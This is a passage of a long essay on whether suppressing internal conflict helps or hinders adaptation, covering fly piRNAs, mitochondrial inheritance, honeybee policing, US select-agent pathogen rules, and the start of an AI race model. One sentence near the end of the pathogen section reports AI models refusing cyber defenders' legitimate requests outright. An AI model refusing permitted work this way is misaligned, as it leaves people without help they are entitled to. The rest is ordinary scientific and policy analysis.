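Blumenstiel, Kingan and colleagues (2025), in *Nested likelihood-ratio testing of the nonsynonymous:synonymous ratio*, looked for evidence in the DNA of three fly species, two of which (*D. ananassae* and *D. willistoni*) carry more transposable elements than the third (*D. melanogaster*). A simple arms-race model predicts that piRNA proteins evolve faster in species with more elements. A simple genomic autoimmunity model predicts similar rates in all three, because in that model the rate depends on how much the number of elements fluctuates.

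The researchers compared 31 piRNA genes with thousands of others. For each set of genes, they divided the number of DNA differences that change a protein by the number that do not. This ratio was higher in piRNA genes than in other genes by a factor of 2.9 in *D. melanogaster*, 2.0 in *D. ananassae* and 2.1 in *D. willistoni*. Only the difference between *D. melanogaster* and *D. ananassae* was statistically clear.

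Neither simple prediction fits, because the species with the fewest elements seems to have the fastest-changing piRNA proteins. More complicated versions of both could still be right, because the current number of elements is a poor guide to how many have been invading. *D. melanogaster*, for example, spread out of Africa fairly recently and has acquired new elements, including the P element in the 1950s, so selection may now strongly favour silencing more of them.

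The proteins may also have changed for reasons unrelated to transposable elements. Flies use piRNAs against *Stellate*, a family of selfish genes on the X chromosome. The thesis *Sexual Dimorphism and Evolutionary Innovation in piRNA-Guided Genome Defense* describes a newly discovered fly protein that increases production of two piRNA proteins to match the large amount of *Stellate*.

### A gene that one element silenced and another restored

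These proteins can do severe damage to a particular gene. *Off-target piRNA gene silencing in Drosophila melanogaster rescued by a transposable element* (Miller, Dorador and colleagues, 2023) describes one example involving *Mps1*, a gene that flies need to separate their chromosomes properly when they make eggs. In one laboratory strain, *Mps1* was intact, but the X chromosomes failed to separate in 182 of 748 cases, compared with two of 1,813 in normal flies.

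The cause was a piece of an element called *Doc*, which had inserted itself into the neighbouring gene, *alt*. The researchers measured RNA in eggs less than two hours old. The embryo's genes are not yet active at that age, so the RNA comes from the mother's germline. They found no RNA from *Mps1*, *alt* or a third gene nearby. All three genes had become sources of piRNAs.

The *Doc* fragment had lost the sequence it needed to start its own transcription. But it lay inside *alt*, so whenever the cell transcribed *alt*, the RNA included a stretch of *Doc* that piRNAs could recognize. Proteins including Rhino and Deadlock then turned the site into a piRNA source. Transcription under their control can run past the end of an element, which is how it reached the neighbouring genes. In flies without working Deadlock, *Mps1* and *alt* came back on.

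An earlier search for mutations that corrected the fault had produced seven strains that still carried *Doc* but separated their chromosomes normally. The team sequenced five of them and found that all five had a new insertion of an element called *Hobo* at the same place near the start of *alt*. With *Hobo* present, *Mps1* and the third gene were fully active again, but *alt* stayed silent. The X chromosomes failed to separate in only one of 557 cases.

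*Hobo* probably stops the transcription of *alt* before it reaches *Doc*, leaving little *Doc* RNA for piRNAs to recognize. The researchers found more *alt* RNA than usual just before *Hobo* and much less after it, which supports this explanation. On its own, *Hobo* would probably harm the fly by silencing *alt*, but it helps a fly that has the *Doc* fragment.

The piRNAs had targeted *Doc* correctly, but the silencing spread too far and caused damage, in response to a fragment that could no longer start its own transcription. The researchers found this case while looking for genes that affect chromosome separation, so it can't be used to estimate how often such damage happens. Miller and colleagues cite a study of two fly strains in which about half of the insertions in gene-rich regions had spread silencing marks to nearby DNA, though such marks do not always silence a gene.

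### Elements that became useful

Silencing might also reduce adaptability, since new insertions sometimes benefit the animal. Miller and colleagues mention an element called *Accord* that inserted near the *D. melanogaster* gene *Cyp6g1* and made it more active, which gave the flies resistance to the insecticide DDT. In *D. simulans*, a *Doc* element near the same gene has a similar effect, and selection has favoured it. *Doc* is also the kind of element that silenced *Mps1*, so whether an insertion helps or harms depends heavily on where it lands.

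The most famous example is in our own immune system. The proteins RAG1 and RAG2 cut and join the gene segments that make up antibodies and T cell receptors, and people who lack either protein have almost no working B or T cells. In 1998 two research groups showed that these proteins could also insert one piece of DNA into another in a test tube, as a DNA transposon's enzyme does. In 2016 Huang and colleagues found a transposon with similar genes in lancelets, small marine relatives of vertebrates. Most immunologists now think that RAG1 and RAG2 came from a transposon that entered an ancestor of jawed vertebrates.

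Flies depend on transposable elements too. They lack telomerase, and retrotransposons that insert themselves at the ends of the chromosomes do its job instead.

Selection spreads useful insertions and removes harmful ones along with the animals that carry them, so these examples do not show that animals would adapt better with less silencing. Suppose that out of 10,000 new insertions, one is useful, 1,000 are seriously harmful and the others make no difference. A biologist who examined the species much later would find the useful insertion but no sign of the 1,000 harmful ones.

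Some failures of silencing are visible in flies. About half of the spontaneous mutations that visibly change a fly come from insertions of mobile DNA, and most such mutations are harmful. An element that multiplies in a germline with no piRNAs against it can also cause sterility, as it did in the daughters from the crosses described earlier.

Silencing did not prevent some mobile DNA from becoming useful. Insects, worms and mammals all have piRNAs, so their common ancestor probably did too, long before a transposon gave rise to RAG1 and RAG2. Silencing reduces the number of new insertions but leaves old ones in the genome, where they can still mutate into something useful. It may also allow more elements to persist by making them less harmful. Because piRNAs work mainly in the germline, an insertion such as *Accord* can still change how active a gene is in the rest of the body.

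A complete loss of silencing is disastrous, but slightly weaker silencing might still help a species in a changing environment. Researchers could test this by exposing many fly populations with either normal or slightly weakened silencing to a new insecticide. They would have to count the populations that died out as well as those that became resistant.

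## Mitochondria, animal bodies and honey bee colonies: when suppression helps adaptation

Nobody has measured whether weaker silencing of mobile DNA would help a species adapt. Biologists have modelled a similar question for mitochondria, and in their model suppressing competition speeds up adaptation.

Mitochondria descend from a bacterium that another cell engulfed about 1.5 to 2 billion years ago. They still have their own small genome, and each cell contains many copies of it, which can compete. A mutation may make one copy replicate faster but make its mitochondrion worse at supplying energy. The mutant copy then spreads, and the cell gets less energy.

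In most animals and plants, offspring inherit mitochondria from only one parent, usually the mother. If both parents passed them on, a fast-replicating mutant could enter a new family line at every mating, much as a transposable element does. When only mothers pass on mitochondria, the mutant is confined to one female's descendants and persists only if they do, like *Buchnera* in aphids. The mitochondria within a cell are also more alike, so selection among them has less variation to act on.

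Bourke counts inheritance of mitochondria from only one parent among the ways complex cells controlled their internal conflicts, but it may have evolved for another reason. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* describes conflict as one of several explanations, and the leading one for over three decades. The question is still open. Exceptions range from occasional leakage of the other parent's mitochondria to regular inheritance from both parents, according to the review *Cytoplasmic inheritance*.

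### Why inheritance from one parent should slow adaptation

Mitochondrial genomes from different families rarely meet, so they have little chance to recombine. If one useful mutation arises in one female's mitochondria and a different one in another's, recombination could bring the two together in a single descendant. Without it, the two lineages compete until one replaces the other, and a useful mutation is lost. Harmful mutations can also spread because they are on the same genome as a useful one. Muller's ratchet, which helped to degrade the genome of the aphid bacterium *Buchnera*, should affect mitochondria too. Inheritance from one parent also halves the effective population size compared with inheritance from both.

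Yet mitochondria do adapt. Christie and Beekman (2016), in *Uniparental Inheritance Promotes Adaptive Evolution in Cytoplasmic Genomes*, cite an estimate that 26 per cent of the established changes to animals' mitochondrial proteins spread because they were useful. To find out how, they simulated a population of 1,000 single-celled organisms, each with 50 mitochondrial genomes. In every generation the genomes mutated, and cells with better genomes left more descendants. The cells then produced gametes, which carried 25 or 5 genomes each and fused in pairs. In one version the new cell kept the genomes from both gametes, and in the other from only one.

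New cells vary less when they keep the mitochondria from both gametes than when they keep only one gamete's. Suppose 40 per cent of the mitochondrial genomes in one gamete carry a useful mutation and none in the other do. If the new cell keeps both sets, 20 per cent of its genomes carry the mutation, which is probably close to the population's average. If it keeps one set, the share is either 40 per cent or zero. When gametes pair at random, mixing the sets halves the variance among the new cells, and halves it again each generation, so selection between cells has less variation to act on.

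With 25 genomes per gamete, the share of the original, unmutated genome fell by 0.215 percentage points per generation when genomes came from one parent and by 0.039 when they came from both. Improved genomes therefore replaced it more than five times as fast under inheritance from one parent. Fewer types coexisted, so useful mutations competed less with each other. An improved type also became common sooner, so the next useful mutation had more genomes in which to arise. Harmful mutations accumulated more slowly too. Reducing the number of genomes per gamete to five helped when both parents contributed, but inheritance from one parent still did better.

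Halving the effective population size improved selection here because the same change made the cells differ more. A small effective population size on its own would still be a disadvantage.

The model leaves out two important processes, recombination and selection among the genomes inside a cell. Without recombination, inheritance from both parents has the drawback of mixing genomes but not the main potential benefit. Christie and Beekman argue that recombination would not make up for the weaker selection, and predict that it would generally speed up Muller's ratchet. That is hard to reconcile with the earthworm bacterium *Verminephrobacter*, which young worms get from both parents and whose genome has not shrunk. When selection among the genomes inside a cell favours the same genomes that help the cell, and is much the stronger force, inheritance from one parent should slow adaptation.

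Christie and Beekman also compared mitochondria with free-living cells that never recombine. In their model, mitochondria gained useful mutations faster if a mutation in one of a cell's 50 mitochondrial genomes affected the cell as much as a mutation in a free-living cell's only genome. When there were equal numbers of mitochondrial and free-living genomes, mitochondria lost this advantage once a mutation affected a free-living cell 20 times as much, which may well be realistic. The model therefore supports the benefit of inheriting mitochondria from one parent instead of two more strongly than it supports the claim that mitochondria adapt faster than free-living bacteria.

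### Bodies that set their reproductive cells aside

Many animals limit conflict among their cells in two ways. They develop from a single cell, so their cells start out genetically identical. Early in life, they also set aside the cells that will produce eggs or sperm. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* does this after only four cell divisions, and if a researcher removes those cells, the worm develops normally but cannot reproduce. A mutant skin or muscle cell in such an animal may still multiply, but its descendants die with the body.

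Setting reproductive cells aside early also reduces the supply of heritable variation. In a plant, the same stem cells produce leaves and flowers, so mutations that occur while it grows can enter its seeds. Plants therefore tend to have more new mutations per generation. If evolution depended mainly on the number of mutations, organisms that set their reproductive cells aside early should have evolved less.

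*Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024) compares 138 species (the abstract counts 129 lineages), mostly animals, plants, fungi and algae, and corrects for how closely they are related. Organisms that set their reproductive cells aside early had more types of cell for their size. The 95 per cent interval for the effect ran from −0.84 to −0.11 on the model's scale. If that scale is logarithmic, as is usual for counts, organisms that set these cells aside late had between 10 and 57 per cent fewer cell types than those that did so early and had the same number of cells.

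The result depends almost entirely on animals and disappeared when the researchers left them out. It was also no longer statistically clear without a correction for the number of cells. Their reconstruction suggests that early separation arose only once among the animals in the sample, though wider surveys point to several origins. One group of green algae also evolved early separation, without a comparable increase in complexity. Animals may therefore have many cell types because of some other trait they share.

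Development from a single cell in every generation made no detectable difference. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) describes many animals that don't develop from a single cell every generation. The freshwater polyp *Hydra* usually reproduces by budding, and for decades laboratories have kept flatworms that reproduce only by splitting in two. An occasional single-cell stage may be enough to control conflict in most species, but these flatworms seem to function well without one.

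Howe and colleagues could not tell whether early separation helps by reducing conflict or by freeing the remaining cells to specialise, since they no longer have to stay capable of producing a whole animal. Either way, the study counts against the idea that complexity requires every cell to have a chance of contributing to the next generation.

### How a conflict over one trait can worsen others

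Conflict can hinder adaptation, even in traits that are not in conflict. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* (Rautiala and Gardner, 2023) showed this by extending Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of adaptation. Fisher represented an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, the optimum as another point, and mutations as random jumps. A mutation spreads if it moves the organism closer to the optimum, so the organism keeps improving.

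Rautiala and Gardner gave the space two optima, one for each of two parties. The parties could be genes inherited from the mother and genes inherited from the father, which may favour different growth rates in the young. Each mutation is controlled by one party and spreads if it brings the organism closer to that party's optimum.

Suppose a single trait has a value of 0.8, and the first party's optimum is 0 while the second party's is 1. A mutation controlled by the first party can spread if it changes the value to −0.7, because that is slightly closer to 0. The trait is now 1.7 away from the second party's optimum, so a mutation controlled by the second party that changes the value to 2.6 can spread next. At 2.6, both parties are worse off than they were at 0.8.

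If we add a second trait, for which both parties have an optimum of 0, the optima become (0, 0) and (1, 0). The organism is at (1, 0). A mutation to (0.3, 0.9) reduces its distance from the first party's optimum from 1 to about 0.95, so the mutation spreads even though it makes the second trait much worse for both parties. Selection later corrects some of the damage, but new mutations in the contested trait keep causing more.

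In the long run, each uncontested trait is off by an amount proportional to the distance between the two parties' optima. The total error grows roughly with the square root of the number of traits, so an organism with four times as many traits is about twice as far from either party's optimum. With two or more traits, each party would on average do better by giving in completely than by continuing the conflict, but neither gives in because that would make it worse off at the next step.

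If traits are modular, so that each mutation changes only one of them, the uncontested traits all reach their optimum and only the contested trait is harmed. Rautiala and Gardner therefore suggest that modularity was an overlooked requirement for major transitions. Based on their calculations, they also suggest that the harm is greatest when the parties are equally powerful and shrinks as one gains control. Suppressing one side of a conflict could therefore improve traits that are not contested.

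This result is purely theoretical and assumes only two parties. The figures above also assume that all mutations are equally likely. In real organisms, most mutations probably change more than one trait but not all of them, so the harm to uncontested traits should lie between the results of the two versions of the model.

### Honeybee workers that destroy eggs

By the same logic, a conflict over who produces the males in an insect colony could make the workers worse at foraging, even though foraging benefits all of them. Male honeybees develop from unfertilised eggs, so workers can lay eggs that would become males even though they cannot mate. Other workers usually eat these eggs, and in some species they also attack workers whose ovaries have started to develop.

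The queen's many matings give workers a reason to do this. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons, who are her brothers, is 1/4. Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen mated with. Sisters with the same father have a relatedness of 3/4, and those with different fathers 1/4. If *k* males fathered equal numbers of workers, the average is 1/4 + 1/(2*k*), and relatedness to a sister's son is half of that:

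1/8 + 1/(4*k*).

If the workers in a colony all have the same father, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.375, higher than her relatedness of 0.25 to the queen's sons. With two fathers, both are 0.25. With 12, about the average for honeybees, her relatedness to other workers' sons is only 0.15. A worker would still gain most from raising her own sons, to whom her relatedness is 0.5, but she also gains by destroying other workers' eggs.

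Relatedness cannot be the whole explanation. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that workers produced. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's, but in 30 of those 43 they produced less than a tenth of the males. European hornet workers, for example, police each other even though their queens mate only once. Hammond and Keller think policing mainly protects the colony's output, because workers that lay eggs spend less time foraging and caring for the young, but they did not measure this loss.

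Policing is not inevitable in colonies with many fathers either. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* reports a colony where the queen's effective number of mates was 3.5, but workers were the mothers of 12 of the 18 males. This ant's nests have many scattered chambers, where a worker might be able to lay eggs unnoticed.

Another potential conflict in honeybee colonies is over which sisters the workers raise as new queens. A worker would benefit from favoring full sisters over half-sisters, but Bourke explains that workers cannot reliably tell the two apart. This prevents the conflict without removing the genetic differences between workers.

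### Colonies with one father and colonies with many

A honeybee colony whose workers have many fathers is genetically diverse, which helps a new colony get established. Mattila and Seeley (2007), in *Genetic Diversity May Be the Key to New Honey Bee Colony Success*, compared newly founded colonies whose workers had many fathers with colonies whose workers all had the same one. The colonies started with similar numbers of workers. Within two weeks the diverse colonies had built 30 per cent more comb, stored 39 per cent more food and foraged at rates 27 to 78 per cent higher.

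By the end of summer the diverse colonies had five times as many bees as the uniform ones and had reared eight times as many males. All the uniform colonies had starved by December. About a quarter of the diverse colonies survived the winter, close to the normal 20 per cent around Ithaca, New York. Since the diverse colonies survived at about the normal rate, the experiment shows how much a colony loses without diversity.

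Much of the difference arose during brief periods when nectar was plentiful. Workers with different fathers tend to specialise in different tasks, and Mattila and Seeley suspect that diverse colonies are better at finding food and directing other bees to it. *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (2004) found that temperatures around the young also fluctuated less in colonies with several fathers. Workers cool the nest by fanning their wings. Those with different fathers start at different temperatures, which keeps the colony from cooling the nest too much, as it would if they all started at once.

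Colonies may keep benefiting when a queen mates with more males than usual. In *Honey Bee Colonies Headed by Hyperpolyandrous Queens Have Improved Brood Rearing Efficiency* (2015), Delaplane, Pietravalle and colleagues inseminated queens with sperm from 15, 30 or 60 males. Colonies in the 30- and 60-male groups raised more young per bee than those in the 15-male group, and a smaller share of their samples contained parasitic mites. An earlier study reported another benefit, more diverse gut bacteria in colonies with many fathers, but the reanalysis in *Independent Studies Using Deep Sequencing Resolve the Same Set* found no significant difference.

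None of these experiments varied policing, so they can't show how a diverse colony would fare if its workers laid eggs freely. They also measured how well colonies coped with the conditions of a season or two, which is different from evolvability.

### Fewer breeders and weaker selection

The evidence on evolution over many generations is less favourable to social insects. A colony may have tens of thousands of members, but only the queen and her mates pass genes to the next generation. Species with large colonies therefore tend to have small effective populations, in which selection is less reliable.

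*Genomic Signature of Kin Selection in an Ant with Obligately Sterile Workers* estimated that 21 per cent of the established changes to an ant's proteins had spread because they were useful, compared with about 50 per cent in fruit flies. Ewart, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Pervasive relaxed selection in termite genomes*, found weaker selection in termites than in cockroaches, their solitary relatives. Some snapping shrimps also live in colonies with few breeders, and *Eusociality Shapes Convergent Patterns of Molecular Evolution across Mitochondrial Genomes* reports weaker selection on most of their mitochondrial genes.

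A second cause affects genes that matter mainly in workers. Sterile workers have no offspring, so selection on such a gene acts only through the relatives they help, and it is weaker when those relatives are less likely to share the gene. The ant study predicts that this selection will be weakest in species with many queens or many fathers per colony. A queen's many matings, which make a honeybee colony better at foraging, may therefore also make it harder for selection to improve the genes involved.

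The small number of breeders results mainly from a few individuals reproducing for the whole colony. Policing helps to maintain that arrangement but did not create it, so these comparisons don't show that policing is to blame. Letting workers lay eggs would add no breeders from outside the family, because a worker's sons would carry only genes from the queen and her mates. *Does Patriline Composition Change over a Honey Bee Queen’s Lifetime?* describes the usual view that queens began to mate with many males only after workers had lost their full ability to reproduce. Colonies may have been able to become diverse because their workers could no longer gain much by competing.

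### Selfish reproduction and useful differences

As in Frank's model of policing, stopping selfish reproduction does not make a group's members alike. Honeybee workers rarely reproduce but still do different tasks, and an animal's cells become muscle, nerve and skin although hardly any can contribute to the next generation. Making every worker or every cell the same would do far more damage than stopping selfish reproduction.

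Inheritance of mitochondria from one parent is a less clear example, because it does make the mitochondria within a cell more alike. It helps adaptation in the model because the variation survives as differences between cells, and selection between cells favours mitochondrial genomes that benefit the whole cell. The effect of suppression on evolvability therefore depends partly on whether variation removed at one level remains available at another.

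Whether suppression helps adaptation also depends on where new variation comes from. Even a useful mutation in a worker bee or a muscle cell is lost when the bee or the animal dies. Honeybees can tolerate this loss because every new queen mates with many males and so produces a new mixture of workers. Preventing parts from reproducing would do more harm to a lineage without such a source of variation.

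Selfish reproduction is sometimes hard to separate from useful variation. The tumour suppressor ARF stops cells that divide in an unusual way, and in zebrafish those included the cells that would have regrown a fin. The two are much easier to separate in honey bees, because other bees can destroy a worker's egg without affecting how she forages.

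## US controls on dangerous pathogens after 2001 and their effect on defensive research

A government that wants to keep anthrax bacteria from terrorists has a harder time separating harmful activity from useful activity than honeybees do. Scientists need the live bacteria to test vaccines and drugs, and an attacker could use the same bacteria as a weapon. Policy specialists call research dual-use when its products could serve either purpose. After 2001 the United States tightened its control of such pathogens and, around the same time, greatly increased its spending on them. The lower-level units here are laboratories and their scientists, almost none of whom meant any harm.

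### How the rules developed

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. He had faxed the supplier a false letterhead that presented his home as a laboratory. Staff became suspicious when he phoned to complain about slow delivery, and police found the vials unopened in his car. No law prevented him from acquiring plague, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse (2015) recounts the case in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* He has an interest in the subject, since he worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which enforces the rules on human pathogens, and co-chaired the committee that drafted the first version.

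A 1996 law led to a list of 42 "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. Anyone who shipped or received one had to register with the CDC, but a laboratory that only kept its existing stock did not. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people, killing five. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had anthrax bacteria, but the CDC knew only of those that had sent or received them since April 1997.

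Congress then passed the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. The act also barred several groups from handling select agents, including people convicted of serious crimes, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, and most visitors from countries the US government considers sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register any select agents they held and introduced background checks, inspections and security standards. It also extended the list of select agents to diseases of animals and crops. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had approval to work with select agents.

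*The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) describes how the controls affected laboratories at the highest containment level, where scientists study Ebola in pressurised suits. Health screening for a new worker took one to two months or longer, and the background investigation took three to 24 months. Inspectors checked each laboratory's inventory against its actual vials. Lisa Hensley, a US Army virologist, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that her clearance for the highest level took about a month in 1998. By 2010, newcomers were waiting six to nine months just to enter the level below.

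### What happened to anthrax and Ebola research

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared publications on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after 2002. For comparison, the researchers used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list of controlled pathogens. They counted papers, authors, newcomers and collaborations, and interviewed researchers by phone.

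Researchers published more papers on both pathogens each year, and more people wrote them. More newcomers entered the field, even after the team allowed for the extra funding, while *Klebsiella* research saw no such increase. More organisations took part, military laboratories collaborated more, and no small group of large institutions came to dominate. But authors also left the field faster, unlike those who studied *Klebsiella*. Morse suggests that some of them were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

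The clearest harm was to efficiency, measured as the number of papers per million dollars of US research funding.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The *Klebsiella* figures come from Morse's account of the study, but Graber, in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, reported that the figures for the comparison organism stayed the same. If Morse is right, papers became more expensive even in an unregulated field, and the cost per paper, adjusted for that increase, rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and only 1.5 times for Ebola.

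The effect on work with foreign researchers was mixed. American and foreign scientists wrote more papers together on Ebola but fewer on anthrax. US researchers also stopped working with some foreign institutions and worked more closely with others. Restrictions on dangerous strains should have had the least effect on anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, yet the decline was in that research. The rules may have discouraged people from work they did not cover, or there may have been another cause, such as a change in what funders wanted.

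Most of the researchers interviewed thought that collaboration had increased since 2002 but had become slower, especially when they needed organisms from abroad. Hensley's laboratory had spent nine months trying to obtain a sample of the virus that killed an American soldier in Afghanistan, after the soldier's body went to a German institute for study. She attributed such delays partly to other countries' laws, which resembled the American ones, and noted that the Army had additional rules.

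### Did the rules make research more expensive?

Some researchers told the team that paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that research money was going on cameras, guards and walls. They had to record exact volumes even when moving small amounts of a pathogen between containers in the same laboratory. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of select agent researchers said they had used research funds for security upgrades. The Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research* reports that the Army's main biodefence laboratory suspended its select agent research in 2009 after finding problems in its system for tracking pathogens.

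The rules very probably raised costs, but security spending alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold increase in the cost of each anthrax paper. In 2002 the CDC expected each institution to spend between $23,400 and $730,400 on compliance in the first year, according to Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents*. If 400 facilities had each spent the maximum, the total would have been about $290 million. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases alone has spent an average of $1.6 billion a year on biodefence research since 2004, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Security would have had to absorb 80 per cent of research budgets to make each paper five times as expensive. Lost time adds to the cost, but even if the work took twice as long, much of the increase would remain unexplained.

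The surge in funding is another possible cause, and it came at almost exactly the point where the study divides its data. The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research* reported that the same institute's bioterrorism budget rose nearly sixfold, from $270 million in the 2002 financial year to at least $1.5 billion in 2003. New laboratories and research teams take years to publish. Suppose each million dollars still produces 17 papers, but three years later. If funding suddenly rises sixfold, papers published over the next three years will still come from the earlier, smaller budgets, and the ratio will fall from 17 to about 3 with no loss of efficiency. Over the first six years it would average about 10. Such a delay could explain part of the fall in the anthrax figure, though probably not all.

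Extra money may also have changed the kind of research scientists did. Morse objects that the study considered neither this nor the rising price of laboratory animals and the expense of using them in high-containment laboratories. He adds that universities increasingly expected scientists to pay their own salaries from grants. The *Klebsiella* comparison should account for a general trend like the one in salaries, but it cannot show how a sudden increase in funding affects a field. A better comparison would be a pathogen that attracted biodefence funding but was not on the list.

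The number of papers published is also a rough measure of how well research protects the public. Shurtleff and colleagues say that high-containment laboratories commonly aim to get vaccines and treatments licensed. Licensing requires rigorous animal trials, which need more staff and documentation than basic research and often compete with it for the same rooms. A laboratory that switched from basic research to vaccine trials might publish fewer papers per dollar while doing more to protect the public.

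The fivefold increase is therefore best understood as the combined result of new rules, new money and a change in the type of research, and the study cannot separate their effects.

### Did the rules reduce the risk?

It is even harder to measure what the rules prevented. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories made 3,412 transfers of select agents and sent regulators 727 reports of possible losses or releases, but none of theft. Investigators confirmed one loss, a fungus that the FBI concluded had been destroyed at a shipping company. This record is reassuring, but it can't show that the rules reduced theft, because there is no equivalent count from before them and thefts may always have been rare.

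The rules would probably stop someone like Harris from buying plague bacteria with a false letterhead, but they were less suited to preventing another attack like the one in 2001. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory for 30 years, sent the anthrax letters. He died in 2008 without standing trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted insider with a legitimate reason to handle anthrax, and a ban on fugitives and convicted criminals would not have excluded him.

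The growth of the field also gave more people access to dangerous pathogens. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist quoted in Scientific American, estimated that the number of institutions and individuals with access to live bioweapons agents had risen 20- to 30-fold in six years. The chief technologist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, told a 2007 hearing that the growth in laboratories and the lack of oversight had increased the risk of an epidemic. The rules may have made each scientist less likely to misuse a pathogen while the funding increased the number who could.

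Attackers may also have other sources. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, microbiologists who examined the policy, pointed out that someone with modest training could collect many select agents from nature. They thought the rules were more useful for pathogens such as smallpox, which no longer circulates. Even that advantage is shrinking as DNA becomes easier to make to order. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) cites a 2024 demonstration in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed how easily a customer could order gene fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but they face the same trade-off as an immune system, because flagging shorter matches catches more threats but also produces more false alarms.

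Nobody seems to have estimated how much the rules reduced the risk of an attack, although a small reduction could justify a large cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the rules waste $500 million of research money a year and that a serious attack would do $100 billion of damage. The rules would then pay for themselves if they cut the annual chance of such an attack by half a percentage point. In one survey that Morse cites, 93 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate select agents, though many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

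### Later reviews and reforms

Casadevall and Relman suggested that many curators had destroyed their collections of microbes instead of registering them. This would be the most direct loss of variation under the controls, because scientists cannot use a destroyed strain to trace a later outbreak or test a vaccine. Morse replied that officials tried to find new homes for unwanted collections, and that nobody knows how many would have disappeared anyway for lack of money.

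Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, later asked scientists, safety staff and companies how the rules had burdened them. Some institutions had given up select agent research because of the expense and paperwork, while others had limited the number of staff with access or cut back on visiting scientists. But the team spoke to a limited number of people and could not say how common these responses were. The team also found little, if any, quantitative evidence on lost knowledge or expertise.

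The main reform was to regulate listed pathogens according to risk rather than treating them all alike. In 2009 a federal advisory board recommended shortening the list or grading it by risk. A presidential order the next year required a top tier, and officials put 13 agents in it. Laboratories that hold these agents need three physical barriers, an intrusion detection system and continuing checks on their staff, partly to guard against insiders. Luiggi reported in *Newly blacklisted pathogens* that the change would also relax some requirements for the other agents. Anthrax and Ebola went into the top tier, so the reform added requirements in the two fields where Dias and colleagues had found the rise in costs.

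Another proposal, from the National Academies' *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), was an advisory committee of working scientists to tell regulators how the rules were operating. More recent proposals concern synthetic DNA. Berman wants governments to require suppliers to screen orders, and describes how funders can encourage screening by requiring researchers to buy only from suppliers that do it.

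Most of the known burdens fell on scientists whom the government had approved, who all had to wait, keep records and pay for security. Officials mistaking honest researchers for terrorists was a smaller problem. Some cyber defenders face a different problem, because AI models refuse their legitimate requests outright. A more accurate background check would not remove the burdens on pathogen researchers, though a faster check or a shorter list of controlled pathogens might.

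Anthrax and Ebola research grew under these rules, but each paper cost more. That growth is weak evidence that other fields could keep growing under similar controls, because the government was also paying for a huge expansion of the research. With a fixed budget, the same rise in costs would have meant fewer papers.

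## Models of an AI race in which punishment can go too far

Nobody has measured how much risk the American pathogen rules removed, so it is hard to say whether they went too far. In a mathematical model, researchers can set the risk and calculate when punishment does more harm than good. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents such a model, in which teams race to dominate a field through AI. The teams, which may be companies or countries, are the lower-level units. They are in conflict because each can get ahead by skipping safety work.

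### The race

In the simplest version, two teams race to complete *W* steps of development. In each round a team either follows safety precautions (SAFE) or ignores them (UNSAFE). An UNSAFE team moves *s* times as fast, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds instead of *W*. It also saves the cost of the precautions. But a team that always plays UNSAFE has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

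The first team to finish wins a prize, *B*, and teams that finish together share it. Teams also make small profits along the way, but these hardly matter when the race is short and the prize is large.

Han and colleagues measure success by average earnings per round. Two SAFE teams each win half the prize in *W* rounds, so each earns *B*/(2*W*) per round. Two UNSAFE teams finish sooner but may lose everything, so each earns (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*). An UNSAFE team racing a SAFE one takes the whole prize and earns (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W*. The SAFE team gets none of the prize, even if the winner has a setback.

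With a prize of 10,000, 100 steps and *s* = 1.5, a team earns the following per round, leaving out the small profits:

| Risk of a setback (*p*) | Both SAFE | Both UNSAFE | UNSAFE against SAFE | SAFE against UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 67.5 | 135 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

At a risk of 0.6, the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would earn more if both played SAFE, but each does better by playing UNSAFE whatever the other does.

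### How imitation selects a strategy

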